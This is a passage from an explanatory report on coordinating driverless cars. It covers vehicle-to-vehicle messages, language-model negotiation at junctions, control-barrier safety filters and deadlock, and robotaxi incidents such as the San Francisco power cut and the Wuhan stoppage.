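| CoLMDriver, with rules | intentions | 83.8 | 66.7 | 77.9 | 76.1 |
| CoLMDriver, with a language model | proposals in words | 85.3 | 67.9 | 78.3 | 77.2 |
| CoSel | detected objects and plans | 89.6 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 85.8 |

The choice of planner matters at least as much as communication. A good planner with no messages scores about the same as CoDriving and higher than either version of CoLMDriver. Measuring what communication adds requires comparing the same system with and without it.

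Li and colleagues compared types of shared data on another benchmark, V2Xverse, where a roadside unit 12 metres ahead of the car sends data to it. CoDriving scored 55.8 without sharing, 56.7 with raw sensor data, 59.1 with features and 63.2 with a simple list of detected objects. Two other methods that combine features scored only 50.8 and 52.0. Each method was run once on 85 routes, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that sending more data leads to better driving.

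A likely reason is that networks trained by imitation rarely get to learn what the messages are for. In the V2Xverse training data, Li and colleagues counted 7,158 causes of braking by the expert driver. The car's own sensors could detect 97.7% of them, and the expert never braked for something ahead that only the roadside unit had detected.

CoSel therefore keeps messages out of the driving network, which proposes many combinations of path and speed and picks one. A separate network predicts how everything nearby will move, including objects that only other vehicles or the roadside unit have reported. If the chosen combination has a predicted collision risk above 30%, the system switches to the closest alternative below that limit.

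The score rose from 57.6 with the planner alone to 62.9 when this check used only the car's own sensors, and to 70.7 when it also used the roadside unit's data. The messages therefore account for 7.8 of the 13.1 points gained, though the 95% interval is wide, from 0.3 to 15.5. In a harder test, Li and colleagues removed all pedestrians from the car's own camera and laser data. CoSel had collisions in 19 of 72 scenarios with messages and in 51 without them. CoDriving also received the roadside unit's data, but its collisions rose from 19 to 32 when its own sensors missed the pedestrians.

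In ordinary driving, communication mostly gives the car more time to react. Li and colleagues found 303 episodes in which something reported only by the roadside unit made the planner's choice too risky. In 73% of them, the car's own sensors confirmed the danger within six seconds, typically 1.4 seconds later. At 10 metres per second, a warning 1.4 seconds earlier gives the car 14 more metres in which to brake.

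*LANTERN* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of individual warnings by running each simulated hazard with and without one, such as a message that a pedestrian is about to step into the lane. With the warning, the average score rose from 34.6 to 75.5 out of 100, and collisions fell from 41.7% of runs to none. The gain was 80.9 points for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle, but only 3.7 for a right turn across traffic that the car's camera could usually detect already. The original driving model, which had no training with such warnings, gained only 10.9 points on average.

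The timing of the warning also mattered. When it came too late to give the car a head start, the collision rate rose to 14.9%. When the warning continued for ten seconds after the hazard had become visible, the car blocked the road or ran out of time in 29.7% of runs, compared with 5.8% normally.

### Negotiating in words

*CoLMDriver* (2025) uses language models to let cars negotiate who goes first. The system identifies the cars in conflict, and their language models exchange proposals. An evaluator scores each proposal for safety, efficiency and agreement, and the cars use its feedback in the next round. A separate network turns the agreed intention into a path. Because language models are slow, this network keeps guiding the car while the negotiation continues.

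Negotiation clearly helps when connected cars are the only road users. In *CoLMIN*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested CoLMDriver, their own negotiating system and the single-car system TCP, first with only the connected cars and then with pedestrians and cyclists added.

| Scenarios | System | Connected cars only | With pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | TCP (no messages) | 73.7 | 74.2 |
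| | CoLMDriver | 88.5 | 77.1 |
| | CoLMIN | 90.1 | 78.9 |
| Crossing a junction | TCP (no messages) | 77.6 | 76.3 |
| | CoLMDriver | 82.1 | 63.1 |
| | CoLMIN | 90.7 | 66.5 |

The cars that did not negotiate scored highest at junctions with pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists take no part in the agreement and can make a plan useless before the cars carry it out.

Negotiation is also slow. In the negotiations that Huang and colleagues analysed, the baseline method took 8.1 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 10 metres per second to travel 80 metres, and reached agreement only 34% of the time. CoLMIN, in which each language model proposes several options instead of one, raised the agreement rate to 86% but took 9.5 seconds per negotiation.

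Language may not be necessary either. In the MDrive results, replacing CoLMDriver's language model with rules lowered the average score by only 1.1 points. In CoSel, cars send each other their positions, plans and next route points, and each car works out the same order of priority from them without bargaining. The car expected to reach the point of conflict first goes first, and the others treat that point as an obstacle until it has passed. A fixed index number breaks ties, so four identical cars at a junction would not wait for each other forever. On MDrive's negotiation scenarios, messages between cars reduced the number that hit another vehicle from 21 to 8 out of 175.

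The cars need the same data to calculate the same order in which to go. If one car's update is late, two cars could calculate different orders and both go. CoSel reduces the risk by fixing the order for as long as a conflict lasts, but Li and colleagues assumed perfect communication and did not test delayed or lost messages.

### Servers, strangers and false reports

A central server is a single point of failure, as the slow database in Tennessee showed. The failure of a direct link between two cars affects only those two, but both need compatible equipment.

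At first, few pairs of cars will be able to communicate. If 10% of cars have the equipment and mix at random with the rest, a car and the one directly ahead of it will both be equipped in only 1% of cases. At 30% the figure is 9%, but it falls to 3% if the equipped cars are split equally among three makers whose systems cannot communicate with each other. Roadside units avoid this problem because one unit can serve every equipped car that passes. Makers can also cooperate more easily by sharing lists of detected objects than by sharing features, which are specific to a neural network. In Qu, Chen and colleagues' *CooperDrive* (2026), for example, cars exchange detected objects and each keeps its own driving system.

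LANTERN gives a reason to be cautious about using ordinary language as the common format for messages between cars. When Liu and colleagues reworded the warnings in ways not covered in the model's training, the collision rate rose from zero to 25.7%. A two-metre error in the hazard's position did much less harm, with collisions in 3.4% of runs. Carmakers would therefore need to agree on exact messages as well as on radio equipment.

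Cars that exchange messages would also need to agree on what to do with them. Driverless cars from three makers have already ended up in a standoff with one another. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) expect that negotiation will not always be feasible while vehicles with different levels of automation share the road, and they study how well cars can coordinate by sharing only their status and intentions.

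False messages can be more dangerous than missing ones. Suppose a follower applies 80% of the leader's reported acceleration, and a faulty or malicious message reports braking at 5 m/s² when the leader is driving steadily. The follower immediately brakes at 4 m/s². With the response fitted to Gunter and colleagues' car, it loses about 3 m/s in the first second, before its radar-based control can correct much of the error. Limiting how hard a car may brake until its radar confirms the message would reduce the harm, but it would also give up some of the benefit of communication. Digital signatures can prove which car sent a message, but they can't prove that its content is true.

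CoSel's priority rule has a similar weakness, because a car that always reported an early arrival time would always go first. LANTERN takes its warnings from the simulator's exact record of events, so its results do not cover false alarms.

### Coordinating without messages

Many tasks need no messages between cars. The controllers built for Tennessee smoothed traffic waves in simulation without any, because a car can open a larger gap on its own. A radio link becomes important when traffic in a lane has to be both stable and dense.

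Cars can also coordinate without sending messages when they can detect each other in time and a shared rule settles who goes first. Slowing early at a junction is a signal that human drivers and unequipped cars can respond to as well.

Cars can break even a tie without messages. Suppose two cars stop at a junction at the same moment, each waits a random time of up to two seconds, and each yields if the other starts moving. If a car needs half a second to notice the other's movement, one car goes first without conflict on the first attempt 56% of the time, and within three attempts 92% of the time. A message could break the tie in a fraction of a second, but random waiting also works between cars from different makers, as long as each yields to a car that is already moving.

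## How can collisions be prevented when the controllers are learned?

Coordination sometimes fails, whether or not the cars exchange messages, and the cars must still avoid collisions. This is hard to ensure with learned policies, because nobody can tell from thousands of weights how a car will act in every situation. Developers have four main ways to deal with this and often combine them.

| Approach | Where it acts | Example |
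|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | in training only | points lost for each simulated collision |
| Hand-written override | between the policy and the car | full braking below a certain gap |
| Mathematical safety filter | between the policy and the car | the smallest change to the action that satisfies a safety condition |
| Stock safety system | in the car, beneath the policy | factory cruise control that keeps its own gap |

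### Penalties in the reward

A collision penalty influences what a policy learns, but it does not limit what the car can do after training. Its size also has to be set relative to the rest of the reward. The first Tennessee networks crashed in simulation because a crash ended the other penalties. If driving on were expected to lose 10 points, a collision penalty of 5 points would not teach the car to avoid a crash.

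Even a well-chosen penalty leaves some collisions. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulated 16 connected cars at a roundabout and 12 at a junction without traffic lights, both modelled on real places in Aachen, Germany. They trained ten of their policies with a common penalty based on *time to collision*, the time until two cars would touch if both kept their speed and direction. These policies had 0.86 collisions per kilometre on the map used in training and 1.27 on the other, counting contact with lane boundaries. A policy learns from penalties only in situations that come up in training, so collisions can become more frequent on a new road layout.

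### The Tennessee override

An override replaces the policy's action whenever a simple condition holds. The acceleration controller that Jang and colleagues developed before the 100-car test brakes at 3 m/s², its maximum, when the gap to the car ahead falls below

6 · [ v(1 + 4/30) + 1 − v_lead ]

where v is the car's own speed and v_lead the speed of the car ahead, both in metres per second. The bracket is a closing speed, so the rule triggers when the car is less than six seconds from a collision. But the formula inflates the car's own speed. If both cars drive at 30 metres per second, it counts the follower's speed as 35, and the threshold is 6 · (35 − 30) = 30 metres, a time gap of one second.

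With the true speeds, the threshold would be zero whenever both cars drove equally fast, so a car could follow one metre behind another at 30 metres per second without triggering the override. Jang and colleagues chose the factor 4/30 to give a reasonable gap at motorway speed. The added 1 matters most at low speeds, and it keeps the threshold at six metres in standing traffic.

The team penalized the policy for triggering the override so that the policy would not rely on it for braking. The penalty also gives the network something to learn from while the override is active, because the car then brakes the same way whatever the network outputs, and its movement can't be used to tell which outputs were better.

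The override cannot prevent every collision, because it can brake at only 3 m/s². If both cars are driving at 30 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres and the leader brakes to a stop, the follower needs 150 metres to stop, even if it brakes immediately. It avoids a collision only if the leader takes at least 120 metres, which means braking no harder than 3.75 m/s². Most cars can brake about twice as hard on a dry road. Jang and colleagues used the override mainly to improve training in simulation, and they note that the real cars had many other safeguards.

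### The car's own safety systems

In the 100-car test, the network controlled the cars through their factory cruise control, which also served as a safeguard. Even if the network had failed and constantly requested the highest speed and the shortest gap, the cruise control would have kept a time gap of about 1.2 seconds. Jang and colleagues accepted less precise control so that they could rely on these factory safety behaviours to protect the people in the cars.

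This arrangement is only as safe as the system underneath. Cruise control responds to the vehicle ahead in its lane, so it is of little use at a junction. It can also switch itself off, as it did in the last car of Gunter and colleagues' line of seven when that car slowed below 25 mph. Every car in Tennessee had a driver who could take over, but a driverless car needs a safety system that can bring it to a safe stop by itself.

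### Control barrier functions

A mathematical safety filter changes the policy's action as little as possible, and its designers can prove what it prevents. Many of these filters use a *control barrier function*. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) sets out the method and applies it to cruise control and lane keeping in simulation.

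A barrier function h assigns a number to every state, and the number is zero or higher as long as the state counts as safe. In its simplest form, the filter allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it can approach zero but never cross it.

Take h = gap − 1.5 · speed, which is zero at a time gap of 1.5 seconds. The gap changes at the rate v_lead − v, and the speed changes at the rate a, the car's acceleration. The condition becomes

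a ≤ (v_lead − v + γh) / 1.5

Suppose the car drives at 20 metres per second behind a leader at 15, and γ is 0.5 per second.

| Gap | h | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 15 | +1.67 m/s² |
| 40 m | 10 | 0 |
| 35 m | 5 | −1.67 m/s² |
| 30 m | 0 | −3.33 m/s² |

If the policy requests 1 m/s² at a gap of 45 metres, the filter does not change the request. At 40 metres it reduces the request to zero. From there, if the leader keeps its speed, the filter never has to brake harder than about 1.1 m/s².

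If the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it cannot carry out any action that the filter allows in the last row of the table, even though the state still counts as safe because h is zero. A car can get into this state even when driven carefully, for example if it is following at the required gap at about 22 m/s when its leader brakes at 6 m/s² for a little over a second.

The problem is much worse when the car ahead is stationary. At 20 metres per second and a distance of 50 metres, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 67 metres to stop, even though h is a seemingly comfortable 20.

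A filter therefore needs a guarantee that a safe action will still exist later, which engineers call *recursive feasibility*. Under full braking at a rate b, the example's h keeps falling until the closing speed w has dropped to 1.5b. Over that time it loses

(w − 1.5b)² / (2b)

so h must be at least this large at the start. For the leader at 15 metres per second, this adds only 4 centimetres to the required gap. For the stationary car, it adds 40 metres, and the required distance becomes 70 metres.

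In a first simulation by Ames and colleagues, the car kept its time gap but exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking. They then derived barriers of this kind, which also allow for braking by the vehicle ahead. All such calculations depend on knowing how hard the car can brake, which changes on a wet road. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) describes a version for control limits that vary over time.

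Engineers can add such a filter to a controller designed for another purpose. *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023) adds one to a controller that stabilizes mixed traffic but is not necessarily safe. Safety and stability need not conflict, since a car that always drives at the limit of the example filter is string stable if it reacts without delay and has enough braking power.

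### Who has to give way?

In a single lane, the follower is responsible for the gap. At a merge, either car could prevent a collision, so the safety condition depends on their combined actions. Suppose two cars have to brake by a total of 4 m/s². If each car's filter leaves the braking to the other car, they collide. If each filter applies all the braking itself, both cars brake at 4 m/s², which is safe but may leave both stopped at the merge. A fixed split, such as 3 m/s² for one car and 1 m/s² for the other, works only if both cars use the same one.

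A safety filter can also cause a *deadlock*, in which cars stop before reaching their goals and never start again. For example, two cars may face each other in a narrow street, each with a policy that requests forward motion. The closest action that either filter allows is to stand still, and since neither car moves, the same is true at the next step. Random actions by the policy, which can break ties in training, don't help because the filter reduces every forward request to zero. Driverless cars have already got into standoffs on real streets that look similar, although the cause may be different.

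Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, describe deadlock as a balance of forces on the robots. They prove that deadlocked states exist on the boundary of the safe set, and find that the analysis becomes roughly exponentially harder as the number of robots grows. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) adds that robots deadlock precisely when safety is about to be violated, so the safety filter is working correctly at that moment and making it stricter would not help. Both papers present methods for robots to resolve a deadlock without a central controller.

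Another solution is to decide in advance which robots should yield. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, use a table of numbers that sets how strongly one robot has priority over the other in each pair. A central controller weighs these priorities against each robot's own request. The researchers prove that no deadlock can occur if every stationary robot's own controller requests forward motion and one robot has priority over all the others.

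In a simulation, two robots started 30 metres from a crossing with a target speed of 3 metres per second. The robot with priority went first, and swapping the priorities reversed the order. When the priority robot broke down 10 metres before the crossing and braked hard, the other one went first, whereas a strict order would have kept it waiting for the broken robot.

Rostomyan and colleagues avoided deadlock, but they relaxed the safety condition by a limited amount, since braking power is finite, and compensated with a wider margin. Their simulated robots had a radius of one metre, and the filter used a margin of four metres around the centre of the crossing. They tested only two robots, on straight paths and under one controller, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with many robots.

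### Always leaving room to stop

A car surrounded by others must satisfy several safety conditions at once, and these can conflict. For example, a car merging between two others may have to brake for the one ahead but keep its speed for the one behind. Xu and colleagues designed a filter for connected cars that avoids such conflicts.

Each car broadcasts its state and route once per 0.1-second step. For each action it considers, the filter predicts what would happen if the car took that action for one step and then braked to a stop along its route, while the other cars did the same. It allows the action only if the cars would stay at least 10 centimetres apart until they stopped, and it limits how fast this safety margin may shrink from step to step. Among the allowed actions, it looks for one close to the policy's output. If it finds none, the car brakes fully. Full braking always satisfies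 every condition, because the filter established in the previous step that it was safe.

The filter splits the permitted shrinkage between the two cars in a pair and gives the larger share to the car approaching the other. If two 4.6-metre cars are in the same lane with their centres 15 metres apart, the rear car gets (15 + 4.6) / (15 + 9.2), or 81%. Any split that adds up to 100% is safe, so the formula affects only how freely each car can move.

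Xu and colleagues tested the filter on ten policies from early in training that still collided often. They ran the policies on both Aachen maps with different filters, for a total of 60 simulated minutes per filter. A run "lost the guarantee" if at any step the predicted full braking would no longer have kept the cars within the safety margins.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks to full braking per 1,000 steps | Cars reaching their exit per second |
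|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One step ahead, exact car shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| One step ahead, best earlier design | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Braking prediction over a fixed time | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Full braking instead of any unsafe action | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| New filter, one central controller | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
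| New filter, each car for itself | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

As the cruise control example suggests, filters that look only one step ahead let a car keep its speed until no permitted braking is enough to prevent a collision. Every collision with these filters followed a step in which the filter had no solution. Looking ahead to a full stop mattered more than modeling the exact shape of the cars, since a version of the new filter with simplified shapes also had no collisions.

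With the new filter, a car had to fall back to full braking about once every 30 seconds of driving, compared with once every 1.5 seconds with the filter that replaces every unsafe action. Passengers would still notice this. The higher throughput is partly a result of the simulation's design, because a car that collides starts again on a new route.

### Safety conditions as a training signal

The barrier condition that a safety filter checks can also help train the policy. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) calculate how much an action would violate this condition and subtract a proportional penalty of at most one point from the reward.

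In the cruise control example, at a gap of 30 metres, the condition falls short by 5 if the car keeps its speed and by 2 if it brakes at 2 m/s², and is met if it brakes at 3.33 m/s². If the penalty is one-tenth of the shortfall, the penalties are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. A penalty based on distance would at first be the same in all three cases, because braking takes time to affect the gap. The barrier penalty therefore gives the policy immediate feedback on its action.

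Xu and Alrifaee tested this on small simulated cars with a top speed of 1 metre per second at a four-way junction with several lanes. They do not give the number of cars. They trained all the cars together with a central critic. The test score added one point for every car that reached its exit within a minute, and subtracted one for every collision and a small amount for rough driving. They compared their method with penalties based on distance and on time to collision, and tried each with a range of settings.

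| Penalty based on | Average score over all settings | Best score | Filter correction for the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The last column shows how strongly a safety filter would have corrected the policy's actions, although the cars drove without one. The best time-to-collision policy came within 10% of the barrier penalty's score, so the barrier penalty's main advantage is that it needs little tuning. The averages also depend on which settings the researchers chose to try. A score that combines arrivals and collisions is a weak measure of safety, because ten arrivals and one collision score the same as nine arrivals and none.

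This version of the method did less well in a later test. Xu and colleagues trained ten policies with each of three penalties at the roundabout and the junction in Aachen. The figures are collisions per kilometre without a filter.

| Penalty based on | Map used in training | Other map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| Barrier condition, one step ahead | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Barrier condition, predicted to a full stop | 0.05 | 0.59 |

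The one-step barrier, similar to Xu and Alrifaee's, was only slightly better than time to collision on the familiar map and worse on the new one. Predicting to a full stop helped far more, but it still left 0.59 collisions per kilometre on the new map. That is far too many, so the policy needs a filter there.

The cars can also train with the filter switched on. Xu and colleagues took the ten collision-prone policies and trained each one further on both maps, with a penalty whenever the filter changed an action, much like the Tennessee penalty for triggering the override. No collisions occurred in the 20 training runs, compared with 2.29 per kilometre for policies trained with the time-to-collision penalty and no filter.

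The policies trained with the filter also became safer without it. After training, with the filter switched off, they had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, down from 0.89, while the rate for policies trained without one fell only to 0.59. When switched on, the filter changed 6.1% of their actions instead of 13.7%, and a car fell back to full braking about once every seven minutes.

### Where the guarantees end

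The proof by Xu and colleagues covers every policy and every map, but only under several conditions, none of which holds on real roads. All the vehicles must be connected, cooperate, and share their states and routes without delays or losses. They must move exactly as the model predicts. There must be enough room for every vehicle to stop, both at the start and whenever a new vehicle arrives.

Late messages quickly use up the margin. At 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, 14 times the guaranteed clearance of 10 centimetres. The receiving car can estimate the sender's position from its last reported speed, but if the sender has started braking at 6 m/s², the estimate is wrong by 3 centimetres after a tenth of a second and by 75 centimetres after half a second. The two cars may then also calculate different shares of the permitted shrinkage, which would invalidate the proof.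 False reports cause similar errors. Sensors can replace some of the messages, but they can't measure another car's route.

The simulated cars can always brake at 6 m/s², which stops a car from 50 km/h in 16 metres. On a slippery road where it can brake only half as hard, the car needs 32 metres. The proof also covers only the moments when the controller runs, ten times a second, not the movement in between.

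Pedestrians and cyclists do not broadcast their routes. If someone steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, no safety filter can stop the car in time. To avoid the collision, the car would have to slow down before reaching the van, in case a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected is behind it.

Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 human-driven vehicles, recorded over 115 kilometres at the Aachen roundabout, with cars that used their trained policies and the filter. There were no collisions, and the median travel time fell by 14%, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. However, a system that averaged one collision every 38 kilometres could also have covered 115 kilometres without one, so the safety claim rests on the proof. The ride was also rougher, with about four times as much *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes.

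About 90% of the time saved came before the cars joined the ring. The filter has no right-of-way rule, so it lets a car enter whenever the others can still avoid it. The policies had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating car that was 1.39 seconds from the merging point, while human drivers were that likely to enter only when the car was 3.89 seconds away. In one case, the circulating car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second to make room. At 8.8 metres per second, a car travels 12 metres in 1.39 seconds. A connected car can respond within a tenth of a second, but a human driver who takes a second to react would cover almost 9 of those 12 metres before starting to brake.

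## What has gone wrong where driverless cars already share streets?

The simulated cars in Aachen shared the road only with cars like themselves. Commercial driverless taxis, or *robotaxis*, drive among pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and increasingly among each other. On one day in December 2025, 829 cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove through one part of San Francisco within eleven hours.

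These fleets do not test cooperative control. There seems to be no public evidence that any of them runs policies trained together to improve traffic flow. Waymo does not seem to have said that its cars coordinate with one another on the road, and its descriptions concern one car at a time. According to its help page, a car plans its route from maps and its own sensors. In an unclear situation, such as a building site with an odd arrangement of cones, the car sends a question to a member of staff, who can view its cameras and reply (Waymo, 2024). Other operators may work differently.

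Cars in one fleet share software, maps, servers and remote staff, and the company can instruct them all at once, for example to pull over. Public accounts of incidents rarely reveal whether a mistake came from a learned network, hand-written code or a company procedure. The incidents are therefore better evidence about the effects of using the same systems across a fleet than about learned control.

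### A good crash record

Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a Waymo analysis that Fortune reported that November. A Waymo representative told San Francisco supervisors that crashes in the city with serious injuries or worse were down by 88%, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

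Injury crashes per mile measure how one car drives. A car that stops in a junction for half an hour adds nothing to the count unless someone hits it, even if it holds up a hundred drivers or an ambulance. A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers and still block roads more often.

California collects figures on *stoppage events*, which its regulator defines as stops of two minutes or more in which the car cannot continue without outside help. But Waymo treats the figures in its quarterly reports as confidential and has published the number for only one day, the day of the San Francisco power cut.

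### Cars waiting for each other

In October 2026 a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, got into a standoff on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, while pedestrians filmed them. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) suggests that developers prepared their cars for the erratic behaviour of human drivers, but the cars now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. This explanation fits the simulations in which policies froze or did worse among unfamiliar partners, but a video can't show why each car stopped.

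In a second Austin incident, a week or so later, a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos (Alvarez (2026), *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, with photographs). Better coordination between the cars would not have prevented the driving error, but it might have shortened the jam.

Cars from a single company can block each other too. In December 2025, two Waymos touched at low speed while turning round in a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third could not get past. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* mentions that a man in a yellow vest came to deal with it. Both cars ran the same software and had a link to the same company, but this did not prevent the contact or clear the street. The two cars may have stayed put because of the contact rather than because each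 was yielding to the other.

We know about these incidents because someone filmed them, and nobody publishes how many encounters between robotaxis go smoothly, so we cannot tell how often standoffs happen. But opportunities for standoffs grow faster than the fleets, because the number of encounters rises with the square of robotaxis' share of traffic, as it does for radio-equipped cars. Ten times as many robotaxis would meet each other about 100 times as often.

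### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

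According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California regulator, traffic signals began to fail at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests from the cars rose far above normal. Answers came late, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. At 5:55 p.m. the company suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

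Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition, or about two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). SFCTA also reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is the number of stops. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

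The cars' handling of dark signals was therefore not the main problem. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars. They make sense for each individual car, but they take up the time of remote assistants, and the company has only about 70 of them, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a system in which staff answer requests from driverless cars fails. Suppose 800 cars are on the road, each has a 1% chance of sending a request in any given minute, and the staff can answer 15 requests a minute. On average 8 requests arrive each minute, and more than 15 arrive in fewer than one minute in a hundred, so there is almost never a queue. If a power cut raises the chance to 5%, about 40 requests arrive in the first minute and 25 go unanswered. Waiting cars send no new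 requests, so the queue stops growing at about 500 cars. The other 300 then send 15 requests a minute on average, as many as the staff can answer.

The stopped cars were hard to clear partly because they blocked each other. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos crowded the junction outside his home and his Uber driver had to swerve between them. Bryant Walker Smith, a scholar of the law of automated driving, also saw cars blocking each other in pictures from that day. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* points out that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, for example, they may clear a car to proceed while another is still in its way.

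Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. One advantage of identical software is that updates like these reach every car quickly. But they also make every car more likely to proceed through dark signals without a request, so a mistake in an update would spread just as widely.

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

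On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", and a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were involved (Reuters (2026)). Some stopped on elevated roads, with passengers inside for up to two hours (Gioino (2026)). A few weeks later, the Chinese authorities suspended new permits.

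For *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) spoke to a passenger who had repeatedly failed to reach customer service. After about 30 minutes, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought the link between the cars and Baidu's servers was a more likely cause than the driving software. Neither explanation is confirmed, and news reports at the time described the cause as still under investigation.

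If the link did fail, the cars may have done what their designers intended. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggest that the fault triggered a "safe stop", which may not have been designed for large-scale failures. Stopping is reasonable when one car loses contact with its operator, because other drivers can go round it, but a hundred cars that stop in traffic at once can close roads. Videos also showed that other vehicles had run into some of the stationary cars. Zhu would have had the cars pull over, which requires them to keep driving safely for a little longer without the link.

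### Why copies fail together

Suppose a city has 100 robotaxis and each gets stuck on 1% of days. On average, one car gets stuck per day whether or not the failures share a cause, but a shared cause can make many cars get stuck on the same day.

| | Independent failures | One cause shared by all | Half the failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of stuck cars per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Days with at least one stuck car | 63% | 1% | 40% |
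| Days with ten or more stuck cars | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Stuck cars on the worst day in 100 | about 4 | 100 | about 50 |

In the last column, a shared cause occurs on one day in 100 and stops each car with 50% probability. The other failures are independent.

If cars fail independently, the company needs a recovery crew that can handle a few cars a day. Ten cars would fail on the same day about once in 36,000 years. If the failures share a cause, the same crew has no cars to recover on 99 days out of 100 and the whole fleet to recover on the other. Rates such as stops per car or per mile are the same in all three columns, so they don't show this difference.

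Even a weak link between the cars matters if there are enough of them. If n cars each fail with probability p, and the correlation between the failures of any two cars is ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

A correlation of 0.01 almost doubles the variance for 100 cars and multiplies it by 41 for 4,000 cars, roughly the size of Waymo's fleet in mid-2026. A tester who compared two cars would hardly notice a correlation that small.

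Cars running identical software have the same flaws and respond to the same condition in nearly the same way, so their failures are correlated. Human drivers also make mistakes at a dark traffic light, but some hesitate and others push through, so they rarely all stop at once for the same reason. San Francisco would still have had jams that evening without any robotaxis.

Cars in one fleet share remote staff and servers as well as software, and even rival fleets may use the same mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut knocked out both traffic lights and mobile networks, and raises the possibility that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen.

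Heavy traffic can disable several driverless cars at once. In early July 2026, several Waymos ran out of battery while idling in holiday traffic in San Francisco and blocked roads for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Each stranded car makes the jam worse for those still running.

### The same mistake in the same place

Every car in a fleet can have the same fault without all of them failing at once, if the fault appears only in particular conditions. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis, nearly its whole US fleet, after at least 13 cases in which a car drove into a freeway construction zone (both figures are from ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). The cases occurred in San Francisco and Phoenix, but the US road safety agency said all the recalled cars had the fault (ABC13 Houston,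 *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Most had not encountered the kind of lane closure that triggers it.

When the condition that causes a failure is tied to a place, cars fail there one after another. Over several days, Waymos got stuck while turning right at the same junction in Culver City, California (Fox LA's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*). In the early days of driverless services, a witness saw a car from Cruise, the former General Motors subsidiary, turn into a bike lane, stayed to watch, and saw two more do the same within minutes (Fortune (2023)). After one robotaxi makes an odd turn, the next one from the same fleet is quite likely to repeat it, whereas a human driver's odd turn is little help in predicting what the next driver will do.

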